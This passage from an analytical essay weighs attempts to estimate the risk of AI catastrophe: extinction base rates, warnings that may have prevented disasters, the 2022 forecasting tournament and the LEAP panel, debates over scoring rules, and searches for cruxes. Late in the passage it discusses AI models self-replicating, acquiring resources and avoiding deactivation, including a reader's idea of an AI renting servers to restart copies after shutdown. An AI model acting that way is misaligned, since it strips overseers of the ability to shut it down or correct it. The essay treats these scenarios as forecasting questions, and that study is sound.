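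The size of the supposed bias also depends on how deadly an event was. Ćirković and his colleagues mention that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. If the chance of surviving such an eruption was 90 percent instead of 10, the factor of 5.5 in the anthropic shadow formula falls to about 1.06.

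Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors used the age of our species to estimate the total risk of extinction from all natural causes. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a million, so they consider a higher risk almost impossible. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they treat that figure as a less certain upper limit. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this limit to 1 in 870,000.

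Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether survivorship bias could make these figures misleading. Perhaps a species needs a very long time to develop science and date its own fossils, so only lucky species survive long enough to ask the question. The answer depends on whether a species can ever develop science early. Suppose extinctions come once every thousand years on average, and science takes a million years on average but sometimes develops sooner. Most of the few species that develop it will have done so within about a thousand years, so their histories would be short, unlike ours. When the researchers modelled science as a single chance event, the upper limits on the risk never rose by as much as a factor of two.

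The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop and almost never develops early. That seems unlikely, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the small corrections are a mistake, because making them means taking for granted that observers appeared, which is itself evidence of low risk. He and Snyder-Beattie's group still end up with nearly the same numbers.

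Records of other species and of lesser disasters agree with these limits. The highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie's group recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. As with nuclear weapons, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are reassuring about AI only if the danger it poses resembles older ones.

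### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave a name to predictions that come true because people believe them, as when a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", one that fails because it changes people's behaviour. Merton had already listed published predictions among five sources of unexpected outcomes in 1936, as Mica (2015) recounts in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. His example was Marx, whose failed predictions Popper held against Marxism. Merton suggested that the prediction of growing misery had encouraged workers to form unions, which then slowed the process Marx described.

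The philosopher Hans Jonas defended alarmists in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to laugh at them afterwards because things didn't turn out so badly, when their warnings may be the reason. Jonas is right that we can't judge a warning only by whether the disaster came. But false alarms also end without a disaster, and his defence gives no way to tell them from warnings that worked.

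Scientists could tell whether the warning about the ozone layer was correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there, releasing chlorine that would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. In the same weeks, instruments on a research aircraft flying into the ozone hole showed that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction, rose.

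The 1974 warning missed some details. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surface of icy clouds that the early models left out. But scientists had measured both the damage and its cause before the treaty could have had any effect. After countries cut production, chlorine levels in the stratosphere fell and the ozone layer began a slow recovery, as the theory implied. We therefore have good reason to think that the ozone loss would have become much worse if everyone had ignored the warning.

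The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some faults were missed. A computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. Everyone agrees that many programs needed fixing, but people disagree about how much damage there would have been if only the most important ones had been fixed in advance and the rest repaired as they failed.

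The blog post *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* discusses places that didn't invest seriously in Y2K repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain, and had about as little trouble. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was unnecessary. American schools also seem to have had little trouble, though most still didn't have their essential systems ready in September 1999.

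This is real evidence against the direst forecasts, since anyone who believed them would have expected those countries to suffer badly. It is weaker evidence that the repairs achieved little. Countries that started late could install corrected software that others had already paid for, and some of them relied less on old computers, so American spending may have protected Italy too. Such a comparison would be even less useful for judging efforts to prevent human extinction, because all countries would share the same outcome, whatever each had done.

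### Saved by the warning

A forecaster whose disaster fails to arrive can always say that the warning prevented it. Dorothy Martin's followers warned of a flood, and when none came, they reportedly credited their own goodness with preventing it. Their explanation has the same form as the one for the ozone layer, but nobody had measured an approaching flood or any effect of goodness on floods.

Less extreme versions are common in arguments about AI. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on how to answer people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", includes a list by Will Petillo of warnings that many experts supported. The list describes the ozone hole and nuclear war as true threats that global cooperation averted, and climate change as probably another. Petillo compiled the list from memory, and concludes that we should assume by default that the danger from AI is real. But the evidence for these cases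 is very uneven. Nobody has measured how likely nuclear war would have been without the warnings, and ozone loss probably would not have killed everyone.

How we classify such cases can matter more than how many there are. Suppose there have been ten warnings, and no disaster followed any of them. Laplace's rule, described in the previous section, gives the next warning a 1/12 chance of being correct, or about 8 percent. If good evidence shows that people averted three of those disasters, then those three warnings were correct about the danger. Counting them as correct raises the chance that the next danger is real to 4/12, or 33 percent. If we don't know whether the three dangers were real, it is better to leave them out, which gives 1/9, or 11 percent. A person who assumes without evidence that the three warnings worked raises the original estimate fourfold.

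Dates can sometimes show whether a warning could have prevented the disaster it predicted. Famine in India did not kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, partly because farmers planted new high-yielding wheat. Ehrlich's book could not have caused this, because the agronomist Norman Borlaug had been breeding such wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. Earlier fears of hunger did help to pay for Borlaug's research, so those warnings may deserve some credit, but that doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast. He published it after the main remedy had arrived, and said that nothing could prevent a large rise in deaths.

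If humanity is still in charge in 2050, people who warned about AI will probably say that safety work prevented a catastrophe, and their critics will say that there was never any danger. Both could cite the same uneventful history. The first explanation would be well supported if researchers had measured a dangerous tendency in real systems, shown that it got worse as the systems became more capable, and then found that a particular safeguard removed it.

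## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

There is no agreed historical base rate for an AI catastrophe, so some researchers ask people to estimate the probability. They usually ask AI specialists, who know the technology, or superforecasters, whose short-range forecasts have proved unusually accurate. The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some amateurs forecast world events at least as well as experts.

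### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. They recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and then revised them while arguing in writing with their teams. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, hoping the two groups would learn from each other.

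The AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed their estimates. The median AI expert ended with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster ended with 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians for extinction from any cause of 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the chance of extinction by AI at 12 percent or more and another quarter putting it at 0.25 percent or less.

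The organisers counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. They also asked about a "catastrophe", in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. Neither definition covers a world where everyone survives but AI is permanently in control, so the figures leave out part of what people usually mean by existential catastrophe.

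Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that participants did not persuade each other if they were carefully weighing evidence. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because it would be a long time before anyone could embarrass them over their forecasts for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

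Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, blamed the format. The teams had to discuss 59 questions, and he would have preferred to spend the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. But more time might not have helped, since people in a smaller follow-up study spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and still barely converged.

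Both groups could forecast well enough when they had data. They gave similar answers about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where they could extend a past trend. They disagreed mostly about events that had never happened.

### Paying people to predict each other

If humanity is extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to judge the forecasts, and if it survives, it will still be hard to say which group was right. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that survival is almost as likely with a 3 percent risk of extinction as with a 0.38 percent risk. Someone who had found the two estimates equally credible would still give the higher one a 49.3 percent probability of being right after seeing humanity survive.

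For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how an organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two separate teams, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

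They illustrate the incentive with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say zero, none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too.

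The method has done well where researchers could check it. In one experiment, Karger and colleagues paid some forecasters in this way and others for predicting the real outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. In another experiment, superforecasters ranked 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and the ranking looked sensible afterwards.

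A forecaster who knows something that others don't has a reason to ignore it, since it won't affect the others' answers. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

The larger difficulty for AI is that the example assumes serious work leads everyone to the same answer. If careful people reach very different answers, the best way to win is to guess the conventional answer. Now that the 2022 medians are public, anyone in a later tournament can start from them and adjust a little.

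In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction. This would support the superforecasters' view if people who are good at predicting other participants' forecasts were also good at predicting events up to the end of the century. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups predicted experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, which may fully explain their advantage.

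### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported in September that both groups had underestimated AI. They had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
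| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but most of them reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Also, the questions were about what AI can do, so someone could have predicted the olympiad result and still expected AI to be harmless.

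Superforecasters expected less progress in climate technology than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate, though both groups expected too much. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters had also expected less progress in AI than experts did, which made their AI forecasts less accurate.

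Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The no-change rule would also predict human survival every year, and it would be right every year until humans went extinct.

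The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. So neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' better guesses about benchmarks gives much reason to prefer one group's estimate, 0.38 percent or 3 percent, to the other's.

There is also little outside evidence that forecasting skill carries over to the distant future. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that better methods may improve forecasts only for the next one to five years, though they think even this could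 save a great many lives.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

### The expert panel's figures for 2026

The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters over three years. The ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

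| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, so AI accounts for most of the risk.

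Experts on both sides thought rapid progress would leave governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective laws. Most did expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

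The 10 percent forecast for the rapid-progress scenario is slightly below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 for a similar catastrophe without assuming a scenario. The two panels contain different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

To get a single figure from the table, we need the probability of rapid progress. In LEAP's first round, the experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. If all other futures carried the 2 percent risk of the slow scenario, the total would be 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or about 3.8 percent. But the question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but also certain that 23 percent of the panel would call it rapid, should have answered 23 percent. After critics pointed this out, the Institute corrected the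 wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel may also still be underestimating the pace. In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Given what AI systems already do, the row for rapid progress is probably the more relevant of the two.

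The tenth round, in June and July, covered benefits and has no new figures for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid. A person can expect this and, without contradiction, also give a 10 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

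### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such probabilities. They object to restricting what people may do based on numbers that nobody can justify, though they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence.

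Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a number in three ways. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. The insurer's answer might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events, though Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no such group, or reference class, is perfect, but they think extinction by AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would. They say comparisons with extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

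Another way is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, even though no one has seen a very large one hit the Earth. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases and extend that relationship to large ones. Researchers also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, there is no series of small losses of control with a known relationship to large ones, and no physical law for extrapolating from one to the other.

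That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

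Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes is hard to answer. Laplace's rule gave probabilities of doom from 0.5 to 17 percent, depending on which failed predictions went into it. But their argument counts against low estimates as much as high ones. They know of reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Where the burden of proof lies has no bearing on how large the danger is.

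### How long it takes to catch an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record can't make up for poor reasons in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Exaggerating tail risks, which are very improbable events with very large consequences, barely affects a forecaster's score under the usual scoring methods, they say.

Forecasters mostly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. Hers is −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't. With either score, she does best on average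 by reporting the probability she actually believes.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, how many forecasts would we need before F's greater accuracy showed up in the scores?

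1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below 1 percent, which is one event in 100.
2. If the true probability is q and G says 0.01, her Brier score is worse on average by (0.01 − q)². For values of q between 0 and 0.01 this averages about 0.000033.
3. Spread over all the events, including the 99 in 100 where G is perfect, her disadvantage is about 0.00000033 per forecast.
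4. Luck makes individual scores vary much more than this, with a variance of roughly 0.1. The average of N scores therefore typically strays from its true value by √(0.1/N).
5. For luck to shrink to the size of G's disadvantage, N must be about 0.1/(0.00000033)², or roughly a trillion.

With the logarithmic score, G's average disadvantage is larger, about 0.000025 per forecast, and the same calculation gives roughly 160 million. Narayanan and Kapoor put the two figures at about a trillion and about a hundred million. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically exaggerates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

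That goes too far. The totals are so large mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events, so nearly all the luck comes from ordinary questions on which both are perfect. If F and G forecast the same events, that luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough, because around five of those events would happen while G's forecasts imply ten.

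Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A tournament made up of rare events could therefore reveal her exaggeration. But its questions would have to be about things like earthquakes and coups, and a forecaster who does well on those may still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

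Poor scoring can also hide complacency. If an event has a true probability of 1 percent, a forecaster who says zero gets the same Brier score on average as one who says 2 percent. Someone who dismisses every unlikely disaster can have an excellent record for decades. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that current scores do too little to penalise people who ignore tail risks. It also warns that officials who see a 3 percent forecast may act as if the event won't happen.

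The logarithmic score punishes complacency much more harshly, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that some people criticise the score for this, but that it is good at exposing forecasts that are too certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the penalty pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. A footnote to their essay explains it better, by saying that the score rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2 percent should report about 1 percent. They suggest that the middle of her range might be closer to what she believes, but 1 percent is the probability she should give the event, for the same reason that a safety calculation has to allow for the chance that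 it contains a mistake.

### The case for writing the numbers down

Molly Hickman, who helped write up the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor while working for the forecasting website Metaculus. She argued that everyone in the debate relies on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked by how much. A reader of their essay similarly objected that people who think all such forecasts are unreliable can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

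Hickman also thinks that numbers make disagreements clearer, because people understand phrases like "very unlikely" very differently. She imagines one person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. AI then helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent.

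The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she started with. But this helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found the mistake if she had only said "very unlikely".

Probability estimates can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would only call someone an optimist if their estimate was about a thousandth of that.

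Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that crowds can forecast unusual events. In mid-December 2021 Metaculus users gave it a 34 percent chance, while *Foreign Policy* was writing that Moscow probably wouldn't invade. The Metaculus estimate was 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good result, but countries have invaded their neighbours many times, troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the question had an answer within weeks.

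Hickman's last argument is that forecasts put reputations at stake. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should be slower to believe her when she calls it hype. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. The 2025 check limits this argument, because the people who forecast the near future best shared no particular view about 2100.

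### What the forecasts measure

The results of these surveys depend partly on how the researchers asked the questions. In a public survey accompanying the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably wouldn't shift nearly as much, but nobody had tested them. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the true risks might be higher or lower than the medians.

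The results also depend on who answers. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In the same summer, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at around 30 percent, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

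Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risks from nuclear war and pandemics. They may have expected governments to handle every danger badly, or thought the world was more fragile in general.

Comparing answers from the same people removes some of these problems. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk of extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had earlier put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.225 percent, and they put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1 percent if AGI arrived by then. The AI experts' figures were 2 percent and 6 percent. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' at first, and six times when both groups assumed AGI. So both groups thought powerful AI would add to the danger,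 but most of their disagreement was about what would happen once it existed.

Karger defends the surveys as a starting point for argument. Economists have surveyed the same kinds of people about inflation since the 1960s, and he would like a similar record for existential risk. Anyone much more or less worried than the panel could then say what it has missed. This seems a reasonable use for the surveys. A 3 percent median shows that many informed people don't regard extinction by AI as absurd. It would be good evidence about the size of the danger only if the panel would have given a noticeably different figure had the danger been ten times larger or smaller. Panelists revise their forecasts of what AI can do when new models come out, but no comparable events have yet tested their forecasts of extinction.

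## Early tests that both sides accept

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 for decades, but people who disagree about it can look for a question that will be settled sooner and whose answer would change their minds. Forecasters call such a question a crux. Some people worried about AI have instead published a dated scenario that others can check, and a few people on both sides have bet money.

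### Looking for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, one person from each side met on a video call and tried to summarize the other's view. By the end, both groups could do this well.

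The two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. The median sceptic went from a 0.10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant went from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started taking the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but some people survive. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting a million years, so this participant's estimate fell even though they had not become more hopeful that humans would stay in control.

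The participants then proposed questions, nearly all due by 2030, and estimated how the answers would affect their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful each question was by its value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. They give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of a "yes" to some question at 20 percent. A yes would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present estimate:

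0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0

If the average were lower, she would already have reason to lower her estimate. One sceptic noticed this problem during the study, after saying there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realized that the forecast must be too low and decided to raise it tenfold.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score described in the previous section. With a forecast of 25 percent, the woman in the example expects a score of −0.56. Knowing the answer to her question would improve this by about 0.03. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by 0.56, so the question is worth about 5 percent as much as the oracle. The most informative question on the list was also worth about 5 percent of an oracle for the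 median worried participant, and nearly 10 percent for the median sceptic.

That seems quite a lot to learn by 2030 about an event that might happen as late as 2100. But the worried group most wanted to know about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

### The best question they could find

The question most likely to bring the groups closer was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

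Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe by 2100, now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A yes would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them closer, mostly because Yael would become less worried. The researchers averaged the two resulting gaps, giving a yes a 22 percent chance as a compromise between Blake's and Yael's figures, and expected the gap to shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent. (The table's numbers give about 1 point. The researchers seem to have taken their percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) A yes could come at any time, but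 a no comes only when the deadline passes, so Yael and Blake would have to wait until 2031 for a no that would bring them closer.

Two people can disagree widely and still have an excellent crux. In another of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about extinction. Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree about what would follow even if they saw the same thing. The 5 percent figure therefore suggests that most of the dispute is about how to interpret events in the next few years and what will happen afterward.

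The METR question still seems to be open in late 2026. In August 2025 METR judged it unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-5 posed a catastrophic risk by copying itself and escaping control, but AI systems have become far more capable since then. The wording may cause disagreement before the deadline, because a model could pass on an easier reading of "avoiding deactivation" and fail on a harder one. A reader of the forum post *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether an AI could simply rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or would have to break into secure private computing centres, which the reader thought would take a human team of engineers.

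*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by a researcher at ARC Evals, raises the more basic difficulty that directly testing whether a system could avoid shutdown in practice "doesn't seem possible in a lab". It proposes testing whether the system can copy itself under some simplifying assumptions. The study's rules do allow tests that closely simulate real conditions, and they let whoever runs the tests decide what counts as success. METR could therefore answer yes without letting a model loose, but a sceptic could reasonably object that the simulation was too easy.

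### Questions that would change few minds

The study's participants also estimated the chance that AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's remaining problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The median sceptic put it at 20 percent and the median worried participant at 10 percent. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem, arrived in November 2026. It counts as a yes if the AI supplied the key steps. By the participants' own estimates in 2023, a yes should hardly affect their views. The median sceptic expected to put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent after a yes and 0.10 percent after a no. The worried group expected to put it at 20 percent after a yes and about 24 percent after a no, so the proof would slightly lower their estimate.

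People may react differently when such a thing happens. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions, and may not have imagined in detail a world where AI solves the most famous problem in mathematics. But their answers are consistent with the rest of the study. The median person in each group also said it would make no difference if American economic growth exceeded 4 percent, or if peer-reviewed demonstrations in four different fields showed AI models pursuing goals such as acquiring resources. One worried participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

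One question described two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second killing 100,000 or doing $10 billion of damage. Even if both happened, the median sceptic would raise the probability of an existential catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent, which is still far below the worried group's estimate.

Each group said that the most informative development before 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. The sceptics would put the risk of extinction at 1 percent if the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5 percent or more. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Relying on such changes is sensible if experts change their minds only for good reasons, since a new opinion would then be a sign of evidence that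 nobody can yet describe. But it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for others to change their minds first.

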